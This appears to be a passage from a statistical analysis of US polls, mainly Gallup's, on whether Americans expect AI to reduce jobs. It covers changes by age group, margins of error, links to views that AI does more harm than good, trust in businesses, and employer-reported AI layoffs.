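Semafor's mistake is subtler and comes from Gallup. Semafor opens with "two years of improving attitudes" and then reports that nearly eight in ten expect fewer jobs, without giving the earlier figures for that question. A reader could easily conclude that this expectation had been declining until 2026, although about three in four Americans had held it all along.

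## Which groups changed their expectations

The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, the largest change of any age group. The other large increase Gallup singled out was among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%.

| Age group | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | About 67% | 62% | 75% |
| 45–59 | 79% | 75% | 84% |
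| 30–44 and 60 or over, combined (estimate) | 76% | 76% | 78% |
| All adults | 75% | 73% | 79% |

In 2023, older people were more likely to expect job losses from AI. Marken and Nicola report that about two-thirds of the youngest group expected them, compared with 72% of people aged 30 to 44, 79% of those aged 45 to 59 and 80% of those aged 60 and over.

The combined estimates in the table are the average answers the other two groups must have given to produce the national totals. They assume that the four age groups, from youngest to oldest, make up 20%, 25%, 23% and 32% of adults. On that basis, under-30s and people aged 45 to 59 account for nearly five points of the six-point national rise, although they are only 43% of adults. The combined figure for the other two groups rose by about two points. Because Gallup rounds its percentages, the rise could be anywhere from zero to almost five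 points, even before allowing for sampling error.

Changes in the sizes of age groups can't explain the rise, because Gallup weights every wave to match the population by age, and age groups change size very little in a year. Each group's membership also changes slowly. About a twelfth of the people aged 18 to 29 in May 2026 had been 17 a year earlier. The group's figure would have moved by two points only if these newcomers differed by 24 points from the people who turned 30.

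### Fewer young adults expect more jobs

The share of under-30s who thought that AI would increase the number of jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026. The share expecting no effect, calculated by subtracting the other answers from 100%, fell from 24% to 20%. These net declines of nine and four points match the 13-point rise in the share expecting job losses.

Adults under 30 stood out for their optimism in 2025, but they no longer do. Only 5% now expect AI to increase jobs, close to the 6% of all adults who do. They are still less likely than people aged 45 to 59 to expect job losses, but the gap narrowed from 13 points to nine. The remaining gap comes from people who expect no effect, who make up about 20% of under-30s and at most 16% of those aged 45 to 59.

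### Margins of error for age groups

Chance affects the figures for an age group more than those for the whole sample. Suppose that 500 people under 30 took part in each wave, and that the design effect was 2.5, as for the full 2025 sample. The margin of error for the 75% in 2026 is then:

margin = 1.96 × √(2.5 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.060, or ±6.0 points

The margin of error is about ±2.2 points for the full sample's 79%. For the young group, it is ±6.7 points for the 62% in 2025 and ±6.0 points for the 2026 figure. A change in the young group's figure between the two waves therefore has to exceed √(6.0² + 6.7²), or 9.0 points, to be statistically significant. The observed 13-point rise exceeds that threshold, but the true rise could be anywhere from 4 to 22 points.

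Both assumptions could be wrong without changing that result. If a fifth of the 2026 sample was under 30, the group had about 650 members, or somewhat fewer if young people were underrepresented. The rise would stop being significant only if the group had fewer than about 240. A separate Gallup survey, reported in Walton Family Foundation, GSV Ventures and Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), gives a better idea of the design effect for young people. Its margin of ±4.6 points for 916 young people who had left school implies a design effect of about 2.0. With that design effect, a change of eight points would be significant.

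The nine-point rise among people aged 45 to 59 is less certain. With 500 respondents in each wave, it only narrowly exceeds the 7.9-point threshold for distinguishing it from sampling error. The nine-point fall in the share of young adults expecting more jobs is clearer, because the threshold for percentages that small is 5.7 points.

The gap between the two age groups narrowed from 13 points to nine, which could easily be due to chance. The change is calculated from four percentages, each with its own error, and has a margin of error of about ±12 points. Gallup would need roughly 4,500 respondents in each age group in each year to detect a four-point change.

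Gallup highlighted the groups with the largest increases, but the largest of several uncertain changes is usually an overestimate. The 2025 figure for under-30s, 62%, may have been too low by chance. From 2023 to 2026, the increase was about eight points for under-30s and five for people aged 45 to 59. Pew Research Center surveys also make a real dip in 2025 look doubtful. They found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life, and people can become more concerned without changing their minds about jobs.

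### Age patterns in other polls

Pew recruits its own panel, so its results are an independent check on Gallup's. They confirm that young adults' expectations changed most. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026, to 73%, which is similar to Gallup's figure. The share rose by eight points among people aged 30 to 49, three among those aged 50 to 64, and five among those 65 and over.

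| Poll | Youngest adults | Next group | Next group | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | 61% (18–29) | 66% (30–49) | 69% (50–64) | 58% (65+) |
| Pew, June 2026 | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 57% (under 30) | 65% (30–44) | 70% (45–64) | 66% (65+) |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 61% (Gen Z) | 61% (millennials) | 56% (Gen X) | 56% (baby boomers) |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% |

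In Pew's survey, people 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses in both years, but in the Bentley-Gallup survey, people 60 and over were the most likely to expect them in 2023. That group's expectations had probably not changed much by 2026. If the share among people aged 30 to 44 was then between 75% and 80%, the estimate above implies 77% to 81% for the oldest group. Pew found no real difference between under-30s and people in their fifties, while Gallup still found young adults nine points below those aged 45 to 59.

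Pew's "not sure" option probably explains part of this. Another Pew Research Center article, *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), describes older adults as "more unsure" in its full title. If 20% of people 65 and over and 10% of under-30s had chosen "not sure" on the jobs question, the shares among people with an opinion would have been 79% and 81%. That would bring Pew's oldest group into line with Gallup's, but young adults would still be no less pessimistic than older ones. The twenty-year horizon and the different age brackets may also matter.

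CBS News found a pattern much like Gallup's, with people under 30 the least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But 21% of them expected AI to increase the number of jobs, four times the share in the Bentley-Gallup survey a week earlier. Differences between the two panels may explain the gap.

Quinnipiac University's March poll found the reverse. The expectation was most common in Gen Z (81%), defined as adults born from 1997 on, and least common in the Silent Generation (57%), born before 1946. Quinnipiac's youngest group and CBS's differ by 24 points, which is too much to be chance. The wording of the questions is not a convincing explanation by itself, because Quinnipiac's "job opportunities for people" and CBS's "jobs available" could both make young respondents think of their own search for work.

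All three organizations with comparable earlier figures found that job-loss expectations rose among young adults. Gallup found a rise of 13 points in one year, Pew 12 points in two years, and Quinnipiac 20 points in eleven months. Young adults are now more pessimistic than older ones in some polls and less pessimistic in others.

### The education gap in 2023

Expectations also differed by education in 2023, when 80% of adults without a bachelor's degree expected job losses, compared with 68% of those with one. This 12-point gap is far larger than sampling error could explain. Neither Gallup's report on the 2025 wave nor its article on the 2026 results breaks this answer down by education, so the gap may have changed since 2023.

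Other polls suggest that the gap between graduates and nongraduates has closed or reversed. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found almost no difference, with 57% of graduates and 56% of nongraduates expecting fewer job opportunities. In March 2026 the shares were 73% and 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. CBS News published education figures only for white adults, among whom graduates were more pessimistic, 73% to 66%.

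A possible reason is that AI has become better at office work. In the March poll, 50% of employed graduates said they used AI to help with their jobs, compared with 22% of employed nongraduates. Graduates may have concluded from experience that AI could do some of their work. But Quinnipiac's question differed from Gallup's and showed no gap between graduates and nongraduates even in 2025, so only a new education breakdown from Gallup could show whether opinion has shifted in Gallup's series.

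### Possible reasons for the change among young adults

On the Bentley University page for the 2026 results, Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems at Bentley, wrote that students and young professionals fear for a future that depends on how far companies use AI in place of people. He also mentioned the electricity and water that data centers use. He was commenting on a different result, that 79% of under-30s don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. His explanation is plausible, but it is his interpretation, not something respondents said. Concern about the environment could reduce trust in businesses, or increase the share of young people who think AI does more harm than good, without changing job-loss expectations.

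Gallup interviewed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 for its Gen Z survey with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures between February 24 and March 4, 2026, about two months before the Bentley-Gallup wave. The share who said AI made them feel excited had fallen 14 points since 2025, to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful had fallen nine points, to 18%. The share who felt angry had risen nine points, to 31%. Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37%.

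These results show that young people had turned against AI by March, but not that fear for jobs was the reason. "Risks" in the workforce could include mistakes, surveillance or loss of skills as well as layoffs. Anxiety about AI stayed about the same, at 42%, though it would be expected to rise if growing fear of unemployment had been the main cause. Young people had also become more doubtful that AI could help them learn faster, with the share who thought so falling seven points to 46%.

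The report uses cautious language, noting that the change came during labor market uncertainty and public debate about AI and entry-level work. The wording is bolder in the press release, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), whose full title includes "Workplace Fears Mount." The survey is not fully independent evidence, because Gallup drew its adult respondents from the same panel as the Bentley-Gallup survey, and some people may have answered both.

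Researchers disagree about whether using AI makes young people more or less pessimistic. CBS News (2026) suggested that younger people are less likely to foresee job losses because they are more familiar with AI. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said of her university's poll that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions". The Gen Z survey found that 44% of daily users were excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never used it. But excitement among daily users had fallen 18 points in a year, while young people's use of AI had hardly changed. Familiarity may help explain why some young people are more positive than others, but it can't easily explain why the whole group became more negative.

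*Gen Z Sees AI as a Bigger Job Threat Than Immigration* (Allwork.Space, 2025) reports that 59% of respondents to the fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, a regular survey of young Americans, saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. About 45% thought AI would reduce opportunities and 14% expected gains, matching the share of under-30s who expected more jobs in the May 2025 Bentley-Gallup survey. Quinnipiac's figure for Gen Z was similar in April 2025, at 15%, but was 4% by March 2026. Young people may therefore have lost most of their optimism during the winter, though the Harvard question was different and 23% of respondents were unsure.

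Young Americans are also pessimistic about finding work in general. Bluesky Thinking's *The Most Pessimistic Young Job Hunters In The World Live In America* cites a Gallup poll in which 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a job locally, compared with 64% of those 55 and over. People who struggle to find work may blame AI, regardless of what studies of young workers' employment show about the cause.

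### What employers want from entry-level workers

Many employers say AI has changed what they look for in new workers. *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Ash, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education and training. *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey* (Lin, 2026) reports that 68% of the 2,500 people surveyed, all of whom make hiring decisions, said AI had affected the skills they seek in entry-level hires. Larger employers were more likely to say so, with 83% of those with 500 to 999 workers reporting an effect, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten.

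Most of the new requirements are not technical. Lin reports that 83% of employers considered communication skills "very important", while 30% said the same of the ability to use AI tools, the lowest share for any of the eight skills. These requirements could still make it harder to get a first job. NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) reports that nearly half of employers had difficulty finding entry-level applicants who could think critically.

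Employers can change their requirements without cutting jobs. NPR reports that 34% of employers said AI had led them to hire more entry-level workers, 23% said fewer, and 42% saw no effect. These figures count employers rather than jobs, so total entry-level hiring could have fallen if the employers that cut back are much larger than the ones that expanded. Lin also cites a survey of more than 600 recruiters by GMAC, an association of business schools, in which one in three said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. An employer could do that and still hire more people for other junior positions.

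Gallup surveyed employers in August 2026, three months after the Bentley-Gallup interviews, and published the results in December. Young adults can't have been reacting to those results in May, although some may already have encountered the new requirements when applying for jobs.

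## How job-loss expectations relate to the view that AI does more harm than good

In every wave since 2023, Gallup has also asked whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of both, or more good than harm. The share choosing "more harm" rose by eight points in 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by six.

| Wave | More harm than good | Equal amounts | More good than harm | Expect fewer jobs |
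|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 75% |
| 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 73% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 79% |

The two answers have not moved together for most of the series. In 2024, the share saying AI does more harm than good fell nine points, while the share expecting job losses did not change. In 2025, the harm figure did not change and the jobs figure fell two points, which could be chance. Both figures clearly changed only in 2026, and only the jobs figure reached a new high.

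Sampling error can't explain the changes in the harm figure. By the method used above for the jobs answer, a change had to exceed about 2.6 points between 2023 and 2024, and about 3.7 points between 2025 and 2026, to be statistically significant. Each change was more than twice its threshold.

The harm question is also broader than the jobs question, covering everything AI does, from medical research to fake videos, and it is about the present rather than the future. A person can consistently think that AI does about as much good as harm today and that it will leave the country with fewer jobs in 2036.

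### How far the two views overlap

In 2026, 79% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 39% said it does more harm than good. At least 40% of adults (79 − 39) therefore expected job losses without saying that AI does more harm than good. At least 18% must have held both views, because the two percentages add up to 118%.

These limits follow from the published percentages alone, give or take about a percentage point for rounding. The first limit means that at least about half of the people who expect job losses do not say that AI does more harm than good.

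People can expect AI to reduce jobs without thinking it does more harm than good, partly because they see benefits elsewhere. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a September poll, describes Americans as optimistic about AI's scientific advances but concerned about jobs. Berkowitz found a similar split, with optimism about economic growth and concern about jobs.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for the website Our World in Data. It found that when a pollster offers a middle answer, many people choose it and fewer report a positive view. In all five surveys, more people were still negative than positive.

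Polls without a middle answer give some idea of which way people in Gallup's middle group lean. In October 2026, 57% of respondents to an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). If opinion had not changed since May and "bad for society" means the same as "more harm than good", subtracting Gallup's harm and good shares from these figures would split its middle group of 52% into about 18 points for bad and 33 for good. In March, Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The same subtraction gives 16 points for harm and 25 for good, with the rest undecided. The assumptions are generous, but both polls suggest that the middle group leans positive and does not consist only of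 people who think AI does more harm than good but are reluctant to say so.

### The 2024 cross-tabulation

Gallup has published part of a cross-tabulation of the two answers, for the 2024 wave. In the full report on that wave, Gallup (2024), 88% of "AI skeptics", who saw more harm than good, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 59% of "AI promoters", who saw more good than harm.

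Gallup left out the 56% in the middle, but their answer follows from the total. If m is the percentage of the middle group expecting fewer jobs, then:

75 = 0.31 × 88 + 0.56 × m + 0.13 × 59

This gives m = 71.5, or about 72%, though rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 70% to 73%. The table below also shows trust in businesses' use of AI, with the middle figure calculated the same way.

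| Answer on harm in 2024 | Share of adults | Expect fewer jobs | Don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 31% | 88% | 55% |
| Equal amounts | 56% | About 72% (calculated) | About 25% (calculated) |
| More good than harm | 13% | 59% | 16% |
| All adults | 100% | 75% | 33% |

The 29-point gap on jobs between skeptics and promoters is well outside its margin of error, which is about ±6 points with roughly 1,800 skeptics and 760 promoters in the sample. But most people expected job losses, including a clear majority of promoters, so this expectation does not by itself show that someone dislikes AI.

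In 2024, 31% of adults said AI does more harm than good, and 88% of that group expected job losses, so about 27% of all adults held both views. People who expected job losses were much more likely than others to say AI does more harm than good (36% versus 15%), but nearly two-thirds of them did not.

If 88% of people who think AI does more harm than good still expected job losses in 2026, about 34% of adults would have held both views, well above the minimum possible overlap of 18%. Another 45% would have expected job losses without thinking AI does more harm than good.

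### How much of one rise the other can account for

Skeptics are more likely than others to expect job losses, so an increase in their number should raise the national percentage who expect them, even if opinion within each group stays the same. The part of a change that comes from groups changing size is called a composition effect.

The 2024 cross-tabulation gives a way to estimate it. The first line below applies the 2024 rates to the sizes of the three groups in 2025, and the second applies them to the 2026 sizes:

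2025: 0.31 × 88 + 0.57 × 71.5 + 0.12 × 59 = 75.1

2026: 0.39 × 88 + 0.52 × 71.5 + 0.09 × 59 = 76.8

By this estimate, the shift in views of AI's harm accounts for 1.7 points of the six-point rise in job-loss expectations. The other 4.3 points came from people being more likely to expect job losses than those who held the same view of AI's harm a year earlier.

The calculation also works in reverse. In 2024, the harm-over-good view was 21.5 points more common among people who expected job losses than among everyone else (36.4% against 14.9%). If six more adults in every hundred expect job losses, and they hold the harm view at the same rate as the group they join, the national harm figure rises by 6 × 0.215, or 1.3 points. The actual rise was eight points. The 1.7 and 1.3 points can't be added together because both describe the same overlap, and each calculation takes the other change as given.

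Either way, neither rise explains most of the other. In 2024, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell nine points, while the share who expected job losses stayed at 75%. At the same rates, the fall in harm views should have lowered the job-loss figure by about 1.9 points, but the survey could not reliably detect a change smaller than 2.4 points. The flat job-loss figure is therefore compatible with a link of this strength.

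The starting year matters here, as it did for the size of the rise. The job-loss expectation rose by four points from 2024, and changing harm views account for 1.8 of them. The remaining 2.2 points are below the 2.8 needed for significance. Someone who thinks the 2025 reading was too low by chance could reasonably argue that changing harm views and sampling error explain the whole increase since 2024, though they do not explain the whole increase since 2025.

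### Weaknesses in these estimates

Rounding is a small problem, since it could only move the 1.7 points to between about 1.4 and 2.0. The age of the cross-tabulation is a bigger problem, because the two views may have become more closely tied since 2024. If the gaps between the three groups had doubled, the composition effect would be about 3.4 points, over half of the six-point rise.

The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that people who change their minds come to resemble the group they join. Suppose a bookkeeper hears that her firm will replace half the office with software, and as a result decides both that AI will reduce jobs and that it does more harm than good. With a few million people like her, changes in the two answers could be much more strongly linked than the answers themselves are in any single wave. Gallup publishes only totals, so there is no way to count these people.

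A cross-tabulation also does not show what causes what. Fear for jobs may lead people to see AI as harmful, or people who already dislike AI may expect the worst of it on every question, including the one about jobs. Something else, such as a year of bad news about AI, may push both answers in the same direction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of earlier attitude surveys, cites research in which people who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes, but that is a correlation too.

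Gallup could settle the question of composition by publishing the 2024 table again for 2025 and 2026, with the middle group included. If the job-loss expectation had risen evenly across the three groups since 2024, the 2026 figures would be about 90%, 74% and 61%, and the cause would probably be something that affected people regardless of their view of AI. If it had risen only among skeptics, the figures would be about 94%, 72% and 59%, and the two views would have become more closely linked. The 2026 sample has nearly 1,300 skeptics, just enough to distinguish 90% from 94%.

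Establishing which opinion changes first is harder. Gallup would have to interview the same people again and see whether those who expected job losses in one wave were more likely to turn against AI by the next. The Gallup Panel is well suited to this, but probably too few people happened to answer both the 2025 and 2026 surveys for the comparison to be useful.

### Young adults as a test

Adults under 30 offer a better test of this relationship than the national totals, because their job-loss expectations and their views of AI's harm moved in opposite directions before 2026.

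| Group and answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30: more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Under 30: expect fewer jobs | About 67% | Not published | 62% | 75% |
| 30 and over: more harm than good (estimate) | 43% | 32% | 30% | 37% |
| 30 and over: expect fewer jobs (estimate) | 77% | Not available | 76% | 80% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of under-30s who said AI does more harm than good rose by nine points, making them the age group most likely to hold that view. In the 2025 survey they were also the age group most hopeful about job creation, and fewer of them expected job losses than in 2023. Gallup commented that optimism about jobs did not necessarily mean being positive about AI overall. A growing belief that AI would destroy jobs is therefore unlikely to explain why young adults turned against it.

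The nine-point rise is only just statistically significant if Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people under 30 in 2024 and 500 in 2025. It is also possible that fewer young people expected job losses in 2025 but those who did were more upset about them. The young people who expected job losses in 2025 and those who thought AI did more harm than good could even have been entirely separate groups, since the published figures of 36% and 62% add up to less than 100%. By 2026, at least 22% of under-30s must have held both views.

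In 2026, the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share who expected job losses rose by 13. If the 2024 national relationship between the two views also applied to young adults, the rise in job-loss expectations would account for about 2.8 of the 11 points. Fear for jobs may well have added to young people's dislike of AI in 2026, but that dislike was already growing without it.

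Gallup wrote that the share of adults who say AI does more harm than good was nearly the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), but this is because a rise among under-30s almost exactly offset a net fall among older adults. In 2023, adults aged 30 and over were more likely than younger adults to hold this view. The share then fell in every age group over 30, most of all among people aged 45 to 59, where it dropped from 47% to 34% in a single year. By 2026, about half of the decline among adults aged 30 and over had reversed, while the share among under-30s was 17 points above its 2023 level. The combined figures for adults aged 30 and over are estimates that assume under-30s make up a fifth of adults.

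Among older adults, the two views also moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, this group became about six points less likely to say AI does more harm than good and about three points more likely to expect fewer jobs.

### Results from Pew and Quinnipiac

Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. This question is about feelings, but it has a middle answer like Gallup's. The table shows how much each answer to this question and to Pew's jobs question changed between 2024 and 2026, in percentage points.

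| Age group | More concerned than excited | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +16 | +12 |
| 30–49 | +4 | +8 |
| 50–64 | −9 | +3 |
| 65 and over | 0 | +5 |
| All adults | +1 | +7 |

The share of people expecting job losses rose in every age group, but overall concern rose only from 51% to 52%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by nine points, even though slightly more of them expected job losses. Young adults were the only group in which both shares rose by a lot. This age pattern is similar to the one in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

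Pew's overall figure does not follow Gallup's, though. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell by nine points in Gallup's survey, while Pew's measure of concern fell by one. Being concerned about AI evidently differs from judging that it does more harm than good, and people may have become more used to AI's benefits in 2024 without worrying less.

In Quinnipiac's polls the two views did rise together. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points. Some of the increase in the harm figure may have come from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Quinnipiac's two polls cover nearly the same period as Gallup's last two waves, so they support the finding that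 both views became more common within that year. They say nothing about whether the same people changed both answers. (Quinnipiac has not published a cross-tabulation of the two either.)

Answers to Quinnipiac's harm questions also depend heavily on the subject. In March 2026, 64% expected more harm than good in education, up from 54%, while the public was split 45% to 43% on health care. People seem to be combining quite different judgments when they give Gallup a single overall answer.

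### Trust in businesses

Distrust of the companies that use AI is one of the likelier reasons people think AI does more harm than good. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. The share with no trust at all rose from 28% to 31% in the last year, based on Harici's figure for 2026.

In 2024, the view that AI does more harm than good was tied at least as closely to distrust as to expecting job losses. About 52% of people with no trust held that view, compared with 21% of everyone else. The gap was 31 points for distrust and 21.5 points for expecting job losses.

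Even so, distrust explains little of the 2026 rise in the view that AI does more harm than good. Complete distrust rose by three points, which accounts for about 0.9 points (3 × 0.31) of the eight-point rise. Adding the 1.3 points from job-loss expectations gives at most 2.2 points. The combined effect is probably smaller, because many people both distrust and expect job losses, and the sum counts them twice.

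The timing doesn't fit well either. The view that AI does more harm than good became much less common in 2024, when trust rose by only two points, and held steady in 2025, when trust rose sharply. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* quotes two of its professors on the improvement up to 2025. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, suggested that more people had used AI themselves, that it had improved and that it had more good uses. Mareike Möhlmann, an information systems researcher, also thought that use was building trust. Neither explanation can be complete, because trust fell after May 2025 while people kept becoming more familiar with AI.

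In 2024, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI were as likely as all adults to think it does more harm than good (31%), but more likely to think it does more good than harm (22% compared with 13%). Nearly seven in ten of them had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, somewhat fewer than the 77% of all adults.

Young adults account for most of the recent increase in complete distrust. Their share with no trust rose from 29% to 41% in 2026, and the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, they contributed about 2.4 points of the three-point national rise in complete distrust. If the 2024 link between distrust and harm views applies to young adults, distrust would explain 3.7 points of their 11-point rise in harm views, compared with 2.8 points for job-loss expectations. Trust may have mattered somewhat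 more than jobs in this group, but the difference is too small to rely on.

Fear of job loss is also hard to separate from distrust. To some people, using AI "responsibly" probably means not replacing workers with it, so a fear of layoffs can appear in the survey as distrust. In the May CBS poll, two-thirds of respondents thought US government policy would not ensure AI is used appropriately, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that this group was especially likely to expect job losses from AI. People may expect losses partly because they think nobody will prevent them.

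Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI. According to Gallup (2026), 41% of adults trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, two points fewer than in 2025. The share who said businesses have a positive effect on people's lives fell by four points. Both changes are small, but they are in the same direction as the fall in trust on AI.

### Medical advice, driving, hiring and other worries

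Most people are uneasy about specific uses of AI. In 2024, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about its use in hiring decisions, 83% in driving vehicles and 80% in giving medical advice. Each figure was two points lower a year later. Homework help caused the least concern in 2024, but it still worried two-thirds of adults.

Worries about AI in hiring, driving and medical advice are too common to separate people who think AI does more harm than good from people who don't. If 85% were concerned about hiring and 31% saw more harm than good, at least 54% were concerned about hiring but did not see more harm than good. These worries are also about things other than the number of jobs. A person may object to software choosing among applicants because it could be unfair, however many vacancies there are. With driving and medical advice, the obvious fear is that someone gets hurt.

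Marken and Nicola report that in 2023, about two-thirds of adults said AI was worse than people at hiring recommendations, driving and medical advice. By 2026, the share who said AI was worse had fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but had hardly changed for hiring. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person.

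Growing respect for AI's abilities may help explain why the job-loss expectation was higher than in 2023 but the harm figure was not. An AI that drives or gives advice better is safer for its customers but also more likely to take work from people. Respect for its abilities could therefore make people worry less about safety and more about jobs, leaving the harm answer roughly level. This is a guess, since Gallup has not published how people who rate AI highly answered the questions about job loss and harm.

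When people give their own reasons, how often they cite jobs depends on how researchers ask. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Of this group, 27% gave the most common main reason, that AI weakens human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. New Space Economy (2025), a news site that summarized the results, lists 18% for inaccurate information, 17% for loss of human control, 11% for malicious uses such as scams, and 9% for job losses, which is about 5% of all adults.

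*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) found that job loss was the most common fear among 330 people chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants mentioned fewer employment opportunities 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times and misinformation 55 times. They gave about 1.5 fears each on average, whereas Pew asked for one main reason, and only from people who had already rated AI's risks to society as high. Job loss could easily be the first fear that comes to mind without being the reason someone concludes that AI is bad for society. Both sets of answers predate the 2026 wave, and jobs may have moved up Pew's list since.

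The use of AI in advertising is a recent grievance with no direct connection to the number of jobs. In the 2026 survey, 49% of adults had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements, and 62% found it unacceptable to generate people or voices for advertisements, even with disclosure, according to Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026). Negative views of businesses using AI to create advertisements were most common among adults under 30 (66%) and least common among those aged 45 to 59 (38%), 84% of whom expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

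## Possible causes of the rise between May 2025 and May 2026

Gallup did not ask people why they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so any explanation for the rise from 73% to 79% is a hypothesis. A plausible cause must have changed between May 12, 2025, and May 11, 2026, the dates when Gallup finished the two waves of interviews. It should also explain why the increases were large among adults under 30 and those aged 45 to 59, while the other groups combined changed little. If the 2025 figure was too low by chance, the actual increase is closer to four points than six.

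Other polls suggest much of the increase came between April and September 2025. The pollsters asked different questions, so the timing is uncertain, but some of the possible causes came too late to explain a rise in those months.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely reported figures on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the stated reason. AI has had its own category since 2023. Employers rarely gave AI as a reason until the summer of 2025, according to the firm's *Summer Lull Ends* (2025), *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) and *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

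| Month | Job cuts that employers attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | Under 400 | Under 0.1% |
| July 2025 | Over 10,000 | About 16% |
| August–September 2025 | 7,000 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
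| April 2026 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |

The figures for January–June and August–September come from subtracting the firm's running totals. From July 2025 through April 2026, employers attributed about 104,000 cuts to AI, which is 86% of all the AI-related cuts the firm had recorded since 2023. (One version of its March report, *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026), gives too high a total since 2023 because it counts January twice.)

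The record count for May 2026 can't have influenced the survey, because Challenger, Gray & Christmas published it on June 4. The firm's April report came out on May 7, the fourth day of Gallup's interviews, so some respondents had already answered. The latest figure all respondents could have seen was for March, the first month in which employers cited AI more than any other reason for job cuts.

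The 104,000 cuts that employers blamed on AI equal about one in every 1,500 US jobs. Few respondents can have lost a job this way, so if the cuts changed national opinion, they did so mainly through the news. Employers blamed more cuts on AI than before, but the total number of cuts fell, so overall layoffs gave people no reason to become more worried. Employers announced 300,749 cuts in the first four months of 2026, half as many as a year earlier. Most of that drop reflects the mass layoffs of federal workers in early 2025, but cuts outside government also fell by about 10%.

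Employers may cite AI for layoffs that have other causes. In the firm's January report, its chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said it was hard to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs, and that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* also mentions skeptics who question whether AI is the only cause, and companies whose shares rose after they turned to AI. An employer that hired too many people a few years ago may prefer to attribute layoffs to new technology.

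Dow, the chemical manufacturer, said in January that its job cuts were part of a shift to AI and automation. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts the same month. Its chief executive had already said that AI would lead to job losses, but Challenger thought these cuts had more to do with overhiring and layers of management. Even when AI is the real reason for cuts, it may not be doing the work of the people who leave. Challenger pointed out in the spring that some companies were cutting jobs to free up money for AI.

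The count can also be too low. When an employer cites new technology and only hints at AI, the firm that compiles the count puts the cuts in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which had 20,219 cuts in 2025. The July 2026 report describes a borderline case at Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system that cut 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, and hospital leaders called that misleading. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, also reports that companies may file AI-related cuts under broader labels. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the whole series, partly because the series does not separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones.

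A headline that blames AI for layoffs could raise job-loss expectations even if the employer had simply hired too many people. But if such headlines have a strong effect, the polls should have moved after November 6, when the firm reported that the count had reached 31,039 in October 2025. YouGov's February result was still about the same as its September one.

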